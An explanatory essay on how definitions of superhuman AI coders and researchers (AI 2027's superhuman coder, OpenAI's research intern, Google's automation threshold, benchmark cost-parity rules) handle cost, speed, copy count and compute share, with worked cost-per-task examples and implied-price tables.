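# Cost, speed and compute-budget conditions in definitions of superhuman AI coders and researchers

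## Why a definition of an AI researcher might mention cost

Forecasts of automated AI research describe a future in which AI systems do the work of the engineers and scientists who build AI. Forecasters define milestones along the way, such as the "superhuman coder", and estimate when an AI company will reach each one. Every milestone specifies what the AI can do. Some also specify how fast it must work, how many copies the company must be able to run, or how much the work may cost. These extra conditions can greatly change the date of a milestone, and they affect what one can infer once a company has reached it.

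Suppose an AI can do any week of a company research engineer's work equally well, but at 100 times the engineer's pay. The company has automated coding if "automated" means that a machine can do the job, but not if it means that the company can hand the job over, because it would keep paying engineers to do nearly everything. Now suppose the AI charges what the engineer charges but works ten times more slowly. Ten copies working in parallel would match the engineer's output over a few months, but each week-long task would still take ten weeks, which is a problem if the next decision depends on the result. People who agree about what the AI can do can still disagree about whether to call coding "automated" in these cases.

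Forecasts can depend heavily on how a definition is worded. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another, though that gap doesn't isolate the effect of cost.

### What a finished task costs

Today's leading AI systems are language models. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and then runs it to produce output, which is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the million tokens. An agent is a model inside software that lets it act in steps, such as opening a file, editing some code, running a test, reading the result and carrying on from there. A trained model is a file that the company can load onto as many chips as it has, so many copies can work at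 the same time.

"Speed" can mean tokens per second, or it can mean task speed, which is how much sooner the AI finishes a piece of work than a person would. A model that writes far faster than any engineer can still finish later if it rewrites the same file six times or spends most of the day waiting for an experiment to end. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a background paper to the AI 2027 scenario, uses task speed and notes that an AI that finishes tasks 30 times faster need not write or "think" 30 times faster.

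Running each copy of a model faster also takes more hardware per token. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another AI 2027 paper, gives an example with a hypothetical very large model running on 1,000 inference chips of a kind that might exist in 2027. The chips can serve 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The second setup makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million, so each token takes roughly fifteen times as much hardware. Although the chip and model are hypothetical, the trade-off between copies and speed is real.

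To compare an agent with an engineer, one needs the cost of a *finished* task. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, give the standard formula:

*cost per successful task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ success rate*

The cost of an attempt is divided by the success rate because failed attempts cost money too. An agent that succeeds one time in four needs four attempts on average to get its first success. If it never succeeds, the cost is infinite. For the human cost, Erol and colleagues use the expert's pay for the time the problem needs, and assume that a qualified expert nearly always gets it right.

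The following example applies the formula to a week of software engineering, using invented token counts, token prices and success rates. The philosopher Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, takes a software engineer's cost of $120 an hour from a chart by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. At that rate, a 40-hour week costs $4,800. Suppose an agent attempting the same work uses 50 million tokens per attempt, at an average of $2 per million, so that each attempt costs $100. With a success rate of 50%, a finished task costs $200. At 5% it costs $2,000, and at 2% it costs $5,000, which is more than the engineer costs. The AI in the opening case, at 100 times the engineer's pay, would cost $480,000 per task. To cost that much at $10 per million tokens and a 50% success rate, it would have to use 24 billion tokens per attempt.

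None of the three terms in the formula is a good proxy for the others. In *TreasuryQA Bench (2026)*, a test in which agents search scanned financial records, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had half the list prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for both input and output, yet its average attempt cost $2.45, compared with $1.56 for Opus. Argon took in about 900,000 tokens per attempt at the full input price, while Opus took in about 3,000 at full price and most of the rest from a cache, a store of already processed text that providers charge for at a steep discount. Argon also produced about twice as much output.

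Success rates can hide a price difference just as large. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, gave agents 100 everyday personal tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a dinner party from conflicting records. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts at an estimated $1.10 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at $0.19. By the formula that is about $1.76 per pass for Astra and $0.31 for Sol, for almost the same ability. (These are rough figures. The formula applies to one problem at a time, and averages over a benchmark smooth over the tasks that a model never passes.)

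The number of tokens is the hardest term to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, mostly from 2025, four times each on 500 real software problems. Agentic coding used on the order of 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, mainly because the agent feeds its growing history back into the model at every step. Token use could differ by up to 30 times between two runs on the same problem, although the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Models also tended to use more tokens on the problems that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved, so the cost per success can rise both because fewer attempts succeed and because each attempt costs more. Experts' estimates of how long a person would need predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the problems rated under 15 minutes used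 more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour.

The formula also leaves out the cost of human supervision. Someone has to identify which attempt succeeded, and often has to intervene when one is going wrong. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own researchers use agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. At Ord's rate, half an hour of an engineer's time costs $60, more than many of the attempts above.

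A condition that the AI "cost no more than a person" also has to specify whether it compares cost per hour, per project or for the same result. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the project targeted, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents cost about $22.50 an hour, far below an engineer's rate. But two people working for a week, again at $120 an hour, would cost about $9,600, so the agents' total bill was nearly double. The agents also got a much better result, which the two researchers might or might not have reached with more time.

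### Where the agents get their computing power

An outside customer pays for agents in dollars. An AI company may care more about how many chips the agents use, because it has a limited stock of chips (its "compute") and many uses for them. It trains new models, runs experiments (mostly smaller training runs that test an idea), generates synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from), serves customers, and now runs agents for its own staff.

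Public evidence on how AI companies divide their compute is thin, and most of it separates only research and development (R&D) from serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. Using figures from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference for customers in the same year. Dean gives a finer breakdown, but it is a projection of how a leading company would divide its compute in the AI 2027 scenario.

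| Use of compute | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Internal research agents | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring of AI output | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean calls this split a best guess, and the 2024 column probably understates experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The categories don't match exactly, since a company also trains models it never releases, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with training runs ten times the size of experiments.

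The row for internal agents ends at 6%, and Dean's reason explains why agents and experiments compete for compute. A chip running an agent cannot also run an experiment, and each additional agent produces ideas and code to test. Suppose the company in the last column doubled its agents from 6% to 12% of compute and took the difference from experiments. Experiments would shrink from 35% to 29%, and the experiment compute available per agent would fall by nearly 60%, leaving most of the agents waiting to run their experiments.

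Chips do seem to move between uses this freely. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training and research workloads the company analysed, Astra's share of the chips fell sharply within a week, and about 85% of what it lost went to other models.

The cost of running AI agents is also no longer trivial. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth were each using more than $7,000. At Ord's rate, a researcher would cost $960 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's agents still cost less than the researcher, while the heaviest users' agents cost over seven times as much. OpenAI's own cost of supplying the inference may be well below the list price. Across the research organisation, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every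 day of human work.

### Three kinds of definition

Forecasters are interested in cheap and plentiful AI labour because of its effect on the pace of AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures that effect with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. If one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. This multiplier is different from the increase in the amount of code written. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but from this Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers only that a researcher's effective output had more than doubled, and some colleagues at METR dispute that conclusion. A large enough multiplier could lead to a software-driven takeoff, in which AI capability grows rapidly over months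 or a few years because of better algorithms rather than more chips.

The time horizon is the usual measure of how close present systems are. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the top of what METR could then measure. The measure is ambiguous about cost. METR told Ord that its headline figures show the best performance a model can reach, regardless of cost. Lifland and Jurkovic use the same measure but count a task only if the AI completes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person.

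Similarly, some definitions of AI coders and researchers specify speed, number of copies and share of compute, while others do not. The best-known definition that does is AI 2027's superhuman coder, which must be much faster than its company's best engineer and run in far more copies than the company has engineers, using a small share of the company's compute. Neither AI from the opening case meets this definition.

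Other definitions require only human cost parity, meaning that the AI's work costs no more than paying people for the same result. For example, one of Lifland and Jurkovic's intermediate milestones requires AI to complete month-long software projects "at the same cost and speed as humans". The AI that costs 100 times the engineer's pay fails this kind of condition. The slow AI passes if the condition covers only cost, but it fails this milestone because the milestone also covers speed.

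A third group gives no cost figure. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The description includes no price or speed, so neither AI from the opening case would fail it on those grounds. The AI Futures Project's later milestone, the Automated Coder, also has no figure. It is defined by whether an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Cost can affect that choice even though the definition doesn't mention it.

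Which of these definitions is most useful depends largely on four questions of fact:

1. How do the speed and number of AI workers turn into faster research?
2. How many agents can a company run on a given compute budget?
3. Do new abilities first arrive at a price above that of human labour?
4. If they do, how quickly does the price come down?

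## Definitions that fix speed, number of copies and share of compute

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story, published in April 2025, in which a fictional American company automates its coding and builds superintelligent AI about a year later. In the forecasts behind the story, AI progress starts to speed up sharply at a milestone called the superhuman coder (SC).

### The superhuman coder, clause by clause

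Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition of a superhuman coder (SC), a company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent would finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

The tasks are building and running experiments. The SC does not have to think of the experiments or decide which to run first. Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first SC to do both at least as well as the median researcher at a leading company, but they don't require it. They do require the SC to be able to code in any field that the company's researchers work in.

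Speed here means how quickly the agent completes a task, so a job that takes the best engineer a 40-hour week must take the agent 80 minutes. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that time spent waiting for experiments doesn't count. If the engineer codes for eight hours and then waits a day for a training run to finish, the agent must do the coding in 16 minutes but can also wait a day for the run. Without this exclusion, no AI could meet the condition on work that is mostly waiting. Because the comparison is with the best engineer, an agent 30 times faster than a typical engineer falls short.

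One agent may use several copies of the model at once, for instance by making several attempts at a task and keeping the best. For the scenario's company in 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 5% of compute would run 200,000 copies, which they treat as equivalent to 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, or four copies per agent. That estimate depends on how the company trades off the number of copies against their speed on its chips.

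The two papers base the number of agents on different groups of people. Lifland and Jurkovic require 30 agents for every "research engineer", while Kokotajlo and Lifland require 30 for every "researcher". The 50,000 agents above correspond to about 1,700 researchers. If 1,000 of those were engineers, the first wording would require 30,000 agents and the second 50,000, or two-thirds more. Since Lifland co-wrote both papers, the difference is probably loose wording, not a disagreement.

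Kokotajlo and Lifland also fix the headcount at the number of researchers the company would have had without automation, according to their best projections in 2025. Otherwise a company that laid off half its researchers because AI was doing their work would need only half as many agents to qualify.

The 5% comes from a projection too. Both papers explain that it is roughly the share of compute AI companies are expected to be using for research agents around the time they reach the SC. Dean projects 4% for 2026 and 6% for 2027, and the scenario's company reaches the SC in March 2027. So the limit is based on a guess at what a company would use, not on an estimate of the best share. The company has to be able to run all these agents within that limit, but it doesn't have to actually run them.

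In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland restated the definition. He said an AI is an SC if a company would be indifferent between having the AI and having 30 copies of each of its human coders, all sped up by a factor of 30. He added that the humans in this comparison don't use AI. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, at first thought an SC would need 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers just to match the *ordinary* human workforce, which would be a much weaker milestone.

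Lifland's restatement is easier to remember than the written definition, but it sets a lower bar. It describes copies of the current staff as they are, whereas the written definition requires every agent to work faster than the best of them. It also omits the limit on compute share, so an AI that needed half the company's chips could qualify.

### The researcher milestones that inherit the numbers

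Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) as an AI that can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents. These terms come from the SC definition, so the 5% share of compute also applies. The agents must also be versatile enough, on average, to do the same for the jobs of other top researchers with different skills.

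The next definition, the superintelligent AI researcher, keeps the requirements of 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies, and adds a higher skill requirement. Kokotajlo and Lifland require the AI's lead over the company's best researcher to be twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured in doublings of the value of a researcher's work. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, the AI's must be worth nine times the best researcher's, because doubling the gap means multiplying by three twice. This compares skill alone, before counting the extra speed and copies.

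A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can't arrive before a superhuman coder (SC), since coding is part of an AI researcher's job. The two could arrive together if coding is the last skill the AI acquires.

### What price the numbers imply

None of these definitions states a price, but their numbers together imply one. Dean projects that the leading AI company will spend $30 billion on compute in 2026. If a company with that budget employs 1,000 engineers, 5% of the budget, or $1.5 billion, has to pay for 30,000 agents for a year. If each agent does the work of 30 engineers, together they do the work of 900,000, at about $1,670 per engineer-year, or 83 cents an hour over a 2,000-hour working year.

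At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, a human engineer costs 144 times the most an SC may cost for the same work. The true ratio would be higher, because the definition refers to the company's best engineer, who presumably earns far more than $120 an hour. The agent in the earlier example, which finished a week of engineering for $200, costs $5 per hour of human work replaced. That is one twenty-fourth of the engineer's rate, but still six times the limit for an SC.

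The implied price changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Engineers' work supplied | Price per engineer-year | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 engineers, $30 billion of compute | 900,000 | $1,670 | $0.83 |
| Compute budget triples to $90 billion | 900,000 | $5,000 | $2.50 |
| Staff doubles to 2,000 | 1,800,000 | $830 | $0.42 |
| Agents work day and night | 3,940,000 | $380 | $0.19 |
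| 10 times the speed and agents, not 30 | 100,000 | $15,000 | $7.50 |
| 100 times the speed and agents, not 30 | 10,000,000 | $150 | $0.075 |

If the compute budget triples and the number of agents stays the same, each agent can cost three times as much. An AI whose work costs $2 an hour would fail the definition before the increase and pass after it, without having improved. Doubling the staff halves the permitted price, since twice as many agents must share the same budget. The budget is more likely than the staff to change quickly. Dean projects $120 billion of compute spending over the four quarters of 2027, four times the 2026 figure, which would raise the permitted price to $3.33 an hour if the staff stayed at 1,000.

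A speed multiple may or may not include the hours when an AI works and a person doesn't. AI agents can work day and night, while an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, less than a quarter of the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland note in a footnote that an AI 30 times faster than a person at work is arguably 60 or 100 times faster over a calendar year. Because of this, Lifland would have raised one of their estimates of how much faster progress would be, but Kokotajlo would not.

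All these prices come from multiplying speed by number of copies, which counts one engineer working 30 times faster as 30 ordinary engineers. The fast engineer is probably worth more, because many steps in a project have to wait for earlier ones, and extra people can't shorten that sequence. In a December 2025 correction to the *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland counted a 30-fold gain in speed as 900 ordinary workers in parallel. With 30 times as many agents, the SC then supplies 27,000 times as much labour as the human staff, and the implied price falls to about 3 cents an hour.

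### Why "30 times as cheap" is wrong

Commentators often shorten the definition to an AI that is 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than a human engineer, as do Lifland and Jurkovic themselves. This shorthand describes a considerably easier target than the full definition. At a thirtieth of $120 an hour, an engineer's work would cost $4 an hour, and the work of 900,000 engineers would cost $7.2 billion, or 24% of the compute budget in the example above.

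The shorthand also hides an error about how speed affects cost. Suppose developers find a way for a human-speed agent to do each task with a thirtieth as many tokens. If it writes at the same rate, it finishes each task 30 times faster and at a thirtieth of the cost, as the shorthand requires. But an hour of running the agent costs the same as before, so the company can afford no more agents than before. To run 30 times as many of these faster agents on the same budget, the company needs the cost per task to fall to 1/900 of its original level.

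In his December 2025 correction, Lifland writes that he should have reasoned about speed and number of copies instead of speed and cost. Under the corrected calculation, the gap takes longer to close.

In the example, each of the 30,000 agents costs $50,000 a year to run, about a fifth of the $240,000 an engineer would cost at $120 an hour. Nearly all of the saving comes from how much work each agent does in that year.

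### Amodei's country of geniuses and Altman's research intern

The heads of two AI companies have also attached numbers to their forecasts, though neither gives a test as exact as the SC. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a country of geniuses in a datacenter. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that the resources used to train such a model could run "millions of instances of it", and that the model could take in information and act at "roughly 10–100x human speed". He expects computing clusters to be large enough for this by about 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that he compares the result to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. That figure is consistent with the others, since by simple multiplication a million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the work of 10 to 100 million people.

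Amodei's speed figure is the rate at which the model reads and acts, not the rate at which it completes tasks. He warns that the physical world, or the software the model is using, may respond too slowly for it to keep up that pace. His hardware figure is what the company could run if it gave the model everything it had used for training, rather than a share of its compute. The company could not then use the same chips to train a successor. His definition makes no comparison with the size of the company's staff and sets no limit on cost.

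Still, the two forecasts give roughly similar numbers of copies for the same amount of hardware. Dean projects that training will take 30% of the leading company's compute in early 2027. If that hardware could run one million copies, 5% of the company's compute could run about 170,000, close to the 200,000 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. Amodei's figure would be several times higher if the training hardware could run several million copies. The copies' speeds may also differ, so the comparison is rough.

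Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned hardware but not speed or number of copies. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces Altman's late October 2025 post announcing two internal goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026, "running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that run most AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman's post applies the GPU figure only to the intern, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that the company aimed to run "these advanced AI systems" on that many GPUs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the same two dates on a livestream. The Information's account of his prediction describes the level of research the systems could do and doesn't mention hardware.

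The purpose of the GPU clause is unclear. As a minimum it would be odd, because an intern that needed fewer chips would be a greater achievement. As a maximum it would allow almost anything, from one intern that needs a huge number of chips to hundreds of thousands that need very few each. Altman was most likely describing the scale on which OpenAI planned to use the system. If so, his plan resembles Dean's projections for research agents, which are equivalent to about 160,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and 400,000 in early 2027. Altman didn't say which chips he meant, and newer ones each do the work of several H100s.

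OpenAI staff later discussed the goal in terms of ability. When a reporter from The Information asked about progress towards the intern in mid-2026, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. When OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the goal, its description of the intern also gave no GPU figure. OpenAI may well be running the system on hundreds of thousands of chips, but its claim to have met the goal doesn't depend on that.

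### The case for fixing the numbers

The SC's numbers make most sense given what the definition is for. Kokotajlo and Lifland start their takeoff forecast on the day a company first has an SC and estimate how long it then takes to reach superintelligence, so they need to know how much coding labour the company has just gained. "AI that codes as well as the best engineer" doesn't specify this, because the company might gain the equivalent of a few extra engineers if the AI is slow and expensive, or a million if it is fast and cheap.

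Part of the forecast follows from the numbers in the definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason that an SC, by definition, speeds up the coding part of research by at least 30 times. They raise this to about 100 times to allow for the extra agents and for every agent being as good as the best engineer. They then take up the harder problem of how much the rest of the research process holds the company back, and guess that AI software would improve five times as fast as with humans alone.

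Using the same numbers for the later milestones similarly helps isolate the effect of skills. Because the SC and the SAR have the same speed, number of agents and share of compute, Kokotajlo and Lifland can attribute the increase in their progress multiplier, from 5 to 25, to the difference in skills. If the SAR could also be slower or have fewer copies than the SC, the change in the multiplier would combine the effects of skills, speed and number of copies.

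The limit on compute also lets a company that reaches the milestone use the labour it has gained. Agents compete with experiments for chips, so agents that met the other two conditions but took up 60% of compute would leave little hardware for testing what they wrote. A 5% limit leaves 95% for everything else.

### Objections to the superhuman coder

A projection supports the 5%, but the two 30s look arbitrary, since 10 or 100 would have been just as natural. As the table shows, replacing both 30s with 10 raises the permitted price to $7.50 an hour, and replacing them with 100 lowers it to 7.5 cents.

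This objection matters less for the takeoff forecast than it seems to. An easier milestone would arrive earlier but speed up research by less than a harder one. If the forecasters modelled both consistently, their date for superintelligence would be much the same. Choosing 30 also gave them some outside evidence to use. An earlier study had asked five current or former staff of leading AI companies how much faster progress would be with 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the resemblance to their definition a coincidence, and their version is stronger because all the agents match the best researcher. The objection applies more to anyone who quotes the SC date on its own, as if it were the date when AI learns to code.

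Another complaint is that the standard moves as companies buy more chips, which they are doing very quickly. Epoch AI puts the world's operational AI compute at around 20 million H100-equivalents and estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's total at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year before. That would give OpenAI 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, 5% of which is 100,000 to 150,000. Dean estimates that OpenAI averaged 250,000 in 2024, 5% of which is 12,500. Together, these estimates imply that the hardware available to a would-be SC grew roughly tenfold in little more than a year.

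The standard arguably should vary with a company's compute, because the milestone is supposed to measure how much AI labour a company has, and a company with ten times the chips can run ten times the agents. The definition fixes the headcount so that layoffs don't count as progress, which would be the most important distortion. But the SC still depends on a company's money as well as its technology, so two companies with identical models could reach it in different years.

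The definition can also exclude an AI that has already transformed a company. Suppose an AI matches the best engineer at every coding task, and the company can run the required 30 copies per human engineer, but each copy works at only 10 times human speed. The company then has the equivalent of 300 of its best engineers for each human engineer. It has surely automated coding, but it doesn't have an SC. Neither does a company with 900 agents per engineer, each working at human speed, even though multiplying the number of copies by their speed gives the full 900.

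The speed and number-of-copies requirements add less difficulty than they seem to. Both speed and numbers improve as AI becomes cheaper to run, and Lifland and Jurkovic treat them as a single step that follows once the AI has the ability. Their model also lets research speed up gradually, so an AI that falls just short of the definition still speeds up research almost as much as one that meets it. This answers the objection as it applies to the forecast, but the SC is still not a good name for the point when a company no longer needs human coders. Lifland told AXRP that the project's later modelling focuses on a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder.

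Checking the definition from outside a company is harder still. An outsider would need to know how many engineers the company has (or would have had), how much compute it has, how many agents 5% of that compute could run, and how much faster those agents are than its best engineer. Outsiders can estimate the first two. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday is relevant to the number of agents, but it covers those the company did run, not those it could have run. It also doesn't measure how the agents compare with the company's best engineer.

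Lifland and Jurkovic could fairly answer that they wrote the definition for a forecast, not for settling bets. They acknowledge that no existing benchmark could show whether a company had passed the steps leading up to the SC, since an AI at that level would already score near the maximum on all of them. But they think it plausible that someone will build suitable benchmarks. These could establish what the AI can do and how quickly, though the company would still have to say how many agents would fit into 5% of its compute.

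## Definitions that require the AI to cost no more than people

The superhuman coder's conditions depend on a company's headcount and chip budget. Definitions that require the AI to cost no more than people depend on neither, but the ones in use compare different things, and an AI can pass or fail depending on which expenses the comparison includes.

### How the definitions word the condition

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, gives the definition as "unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Taken literally, this excludes an AI that does a task only as well as a person and at the same price, because it must be both better and cheaper. It also excludes an AI whose work an engineer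 has to check, because that AI isn't unaided. Since the definition covers every task, one task that the AI can do only at great expense is enough to delay the milestone.

The 2047 and 2116 dates that the AI Futures Project cites both come from an AI Impacts survey. The question behind the later date is about occupations instead of tasks but has the same cost clause, so that clause doesn't explain the gap between the dates.

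Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its AI models, includes a cost condition for automating AI research. A model reaches "automation level 1" if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps this clause. The clause itself does not specify which costs are included or how close "comparable" has to be.

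Google's wording compares the total cost of a team's work, so savings on some tasks can offset higher costs on others. For example, a team might have ten tasks that each cost $100 when people do them. An AI that does nine of them for $10 each and the tenth for $500 costs $590 in total, compared with $1,000 for the people. It passes Google's test but fails the AI Impacts definition, because the tenth task costs more than it does when people do it.

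Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if organisations would find it profitable to make the engineering and organisational changes needed to use it, and could finish them in about a year. The definition therefore includes the cost of switching as well as the cost of running the AI. If an AI does a week of engineering for $4,000 and an engineer would cost $4,800, it saves $40,000 over a 50-week year. A company that must spend $100,000 adapting its systems would need two and a half years to recover that from one engineer's work, but only three months from ten engineers' work. Profit also depends on the value of the finished work, which can be far more than the wage.

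The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, sets a looser limit in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), where its definition of artificial general intelligence lets inference cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labour. Another set of the institute's scenarios caps the computing cost at the salary of a suitable professional in 2025 "using the same amount of time to attempt the task". Because the year is fixed, an AI that met this condition would not later fail it if competition from AI lowered wages.

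Lifland and Jurkovic count a task towards METR's time horizon only if the AI finishes it "at least as quickly and cheaply as humans". They say this condition wouldn't have changed METR's results at the time, because METR had spent less on running the AIs than people would have cost. They also doubt that spending more would have helped much. They guess that an AI from early 2025 that succeeded on 40% of tasks within human cost and speed would have reached only 45–50% if allowed ten times as long. If the cost also rose tenfold, each success would have cost eight or nine times as much.

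A cost condition like this can matter more on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that public models in March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The estimate assumes that the AI's combined budget for tokens and experiments is roughly what a person would cost. At the $120 an hour used earlier, that budget would be about $20,000 for a month-long task and $240,000 for a year-long one, and any money spent on experiments would leave less for tokens.

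### The Human Cost Parity rule

Benchmarks need a cost rule because developers can often raise a score by spending more to let the AI think for longer or try more times. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* asked people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025 on several benchmarks. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction market on one of these questions, reproduces the survey's rule that the AI may not use more compute than the wages of a human doing the same task to the same level could buy.

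This is hard to apply to an AI that solves only some of the questions. People who solved the same share would fail the rest too, and would spend time on them before giving up. The survey's Human Cost Parity calculation handles this in three steps:

1. Rank the questions by what it would cost to pay a person to solve each one.
2. Take the AI's accuracy and add up the human cost of that share of the questions, starting with the cheapest.
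3. Add a charge for the questions that the AI failed, since people with the same score would also have spent money on questions they couldn't solve.

For example, suppose people would spend $100, $200, $400, $1,000 and $3,000 to solve the five questions in a benchmark. An AI answers three of them correctly and spends $1,200 on the whole set. People could solve the three cheapest questions for $700, so without the third step the AI would be too expensive. The third step adds the cost of failed attempts, because people don't know in advance which questions they will fail to solve. If they give up on a question after spending $400, the cost of the hardest one they solve, the two failures add $800. That brings the human cost to $1,500, which is more than the AI spent, so the AI passes.

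The calculation uses the AI's score, regardless of which questions it solved. If the AI had solved the $100, $200 and $3,000 questions, paying people for those same answers would cost $3,300, but the rule would still count the cheapest three. This makes sense if the aim is to buy a score of 60%, because a buyer would start with the cheapest questions. But it penalises an AI that easily solves some problems people find hard.

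If an AI fails the cost test, the fair score is the highest it could reach at human cost, rather than zero, because its developers could have given it a smaller budget. In comments on the Manifold market, Lifland tried a simpler early version of the calculation on OpenAI's o3 model and FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. OpenAI had reported a score of 25% but hadn't said what it spent.

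Lifland's version sets the same budget for every problem in the benchmark, equal to the human cost of solving the hardest problem counted in the score. He guessed that people would need $200 a problem to score 8% and $1,000 to score 25%. His first guess for o3 was $20 a problem for 8% and $10,000 for 25%. If each score rises by a fixed amount every time the budget doubles, people and o3 would both score roughly 16% at about $450 a problem, so that is o3's score under this definition.

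He then took a remark about OpenAI's spending to mean the total cost rather than the cost per problem, and dropped an allowance for the problems being harder than those on another benchmark. These changes lowered his guess for o3's cost to $7 a problem for a score of 8% and $1,200 a problem for 25%. o3's cost now matched people's at about $920 a problem, which raised the score it was allowed under the cost limit by half, to 24%, with no change in the model's ability. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) listed the 24% as unconfirmed because of the doubt about cost.

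Better records make the rule easier to apply. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems, the median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours at an estimated cost of $1,500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 when METR gave it 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and kept the best. The attempts together cost about $1,300, so Binksmith and colleagues accepted the result. One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two forecasts starts from an RE-Bench milestone for which they adopted the survey's criteria, including the cost limit.

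### What counts as cost

One research task shows how much the result depends on how costs are counted. All the figures in this example are invented except the hourly rate. An engineer has to implement a colleague's idea and test whether it improves a small model. The job takes 40 hours at $120 an hour, or $4,800, plus $2,000 of compute for experiments. An AI agent succeeds at the same job only one time in four. Each attempt costs $2,000 for tokens at list price and $1,500 for experiments, and an engineer spends four hours checking the result. The company that built the AI can run it for 40% of the list price.

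| What the comparison includes | Human cost | AI cost | Is the AI cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, and one attempt at list price | $4,800 | $2,000 | Yes |
| All four attempts needed for a success | $4,800 | $8,000 | No |
| The same, at the company's own running cost | $4,800 | $3,200 | Yes |
| The same, with human review | $4,800 | $5,120 | No |
| The same, with experiments | $6,800 | $11,120 | No |
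| The same, against a star researcher | $22,000 | $11,120 | Yes |

The last row is for a hypothetical researcher who earns $2 million a year, or $1,000 an hour, and needs only 20 hours for the work. The AI does the same work in every row.

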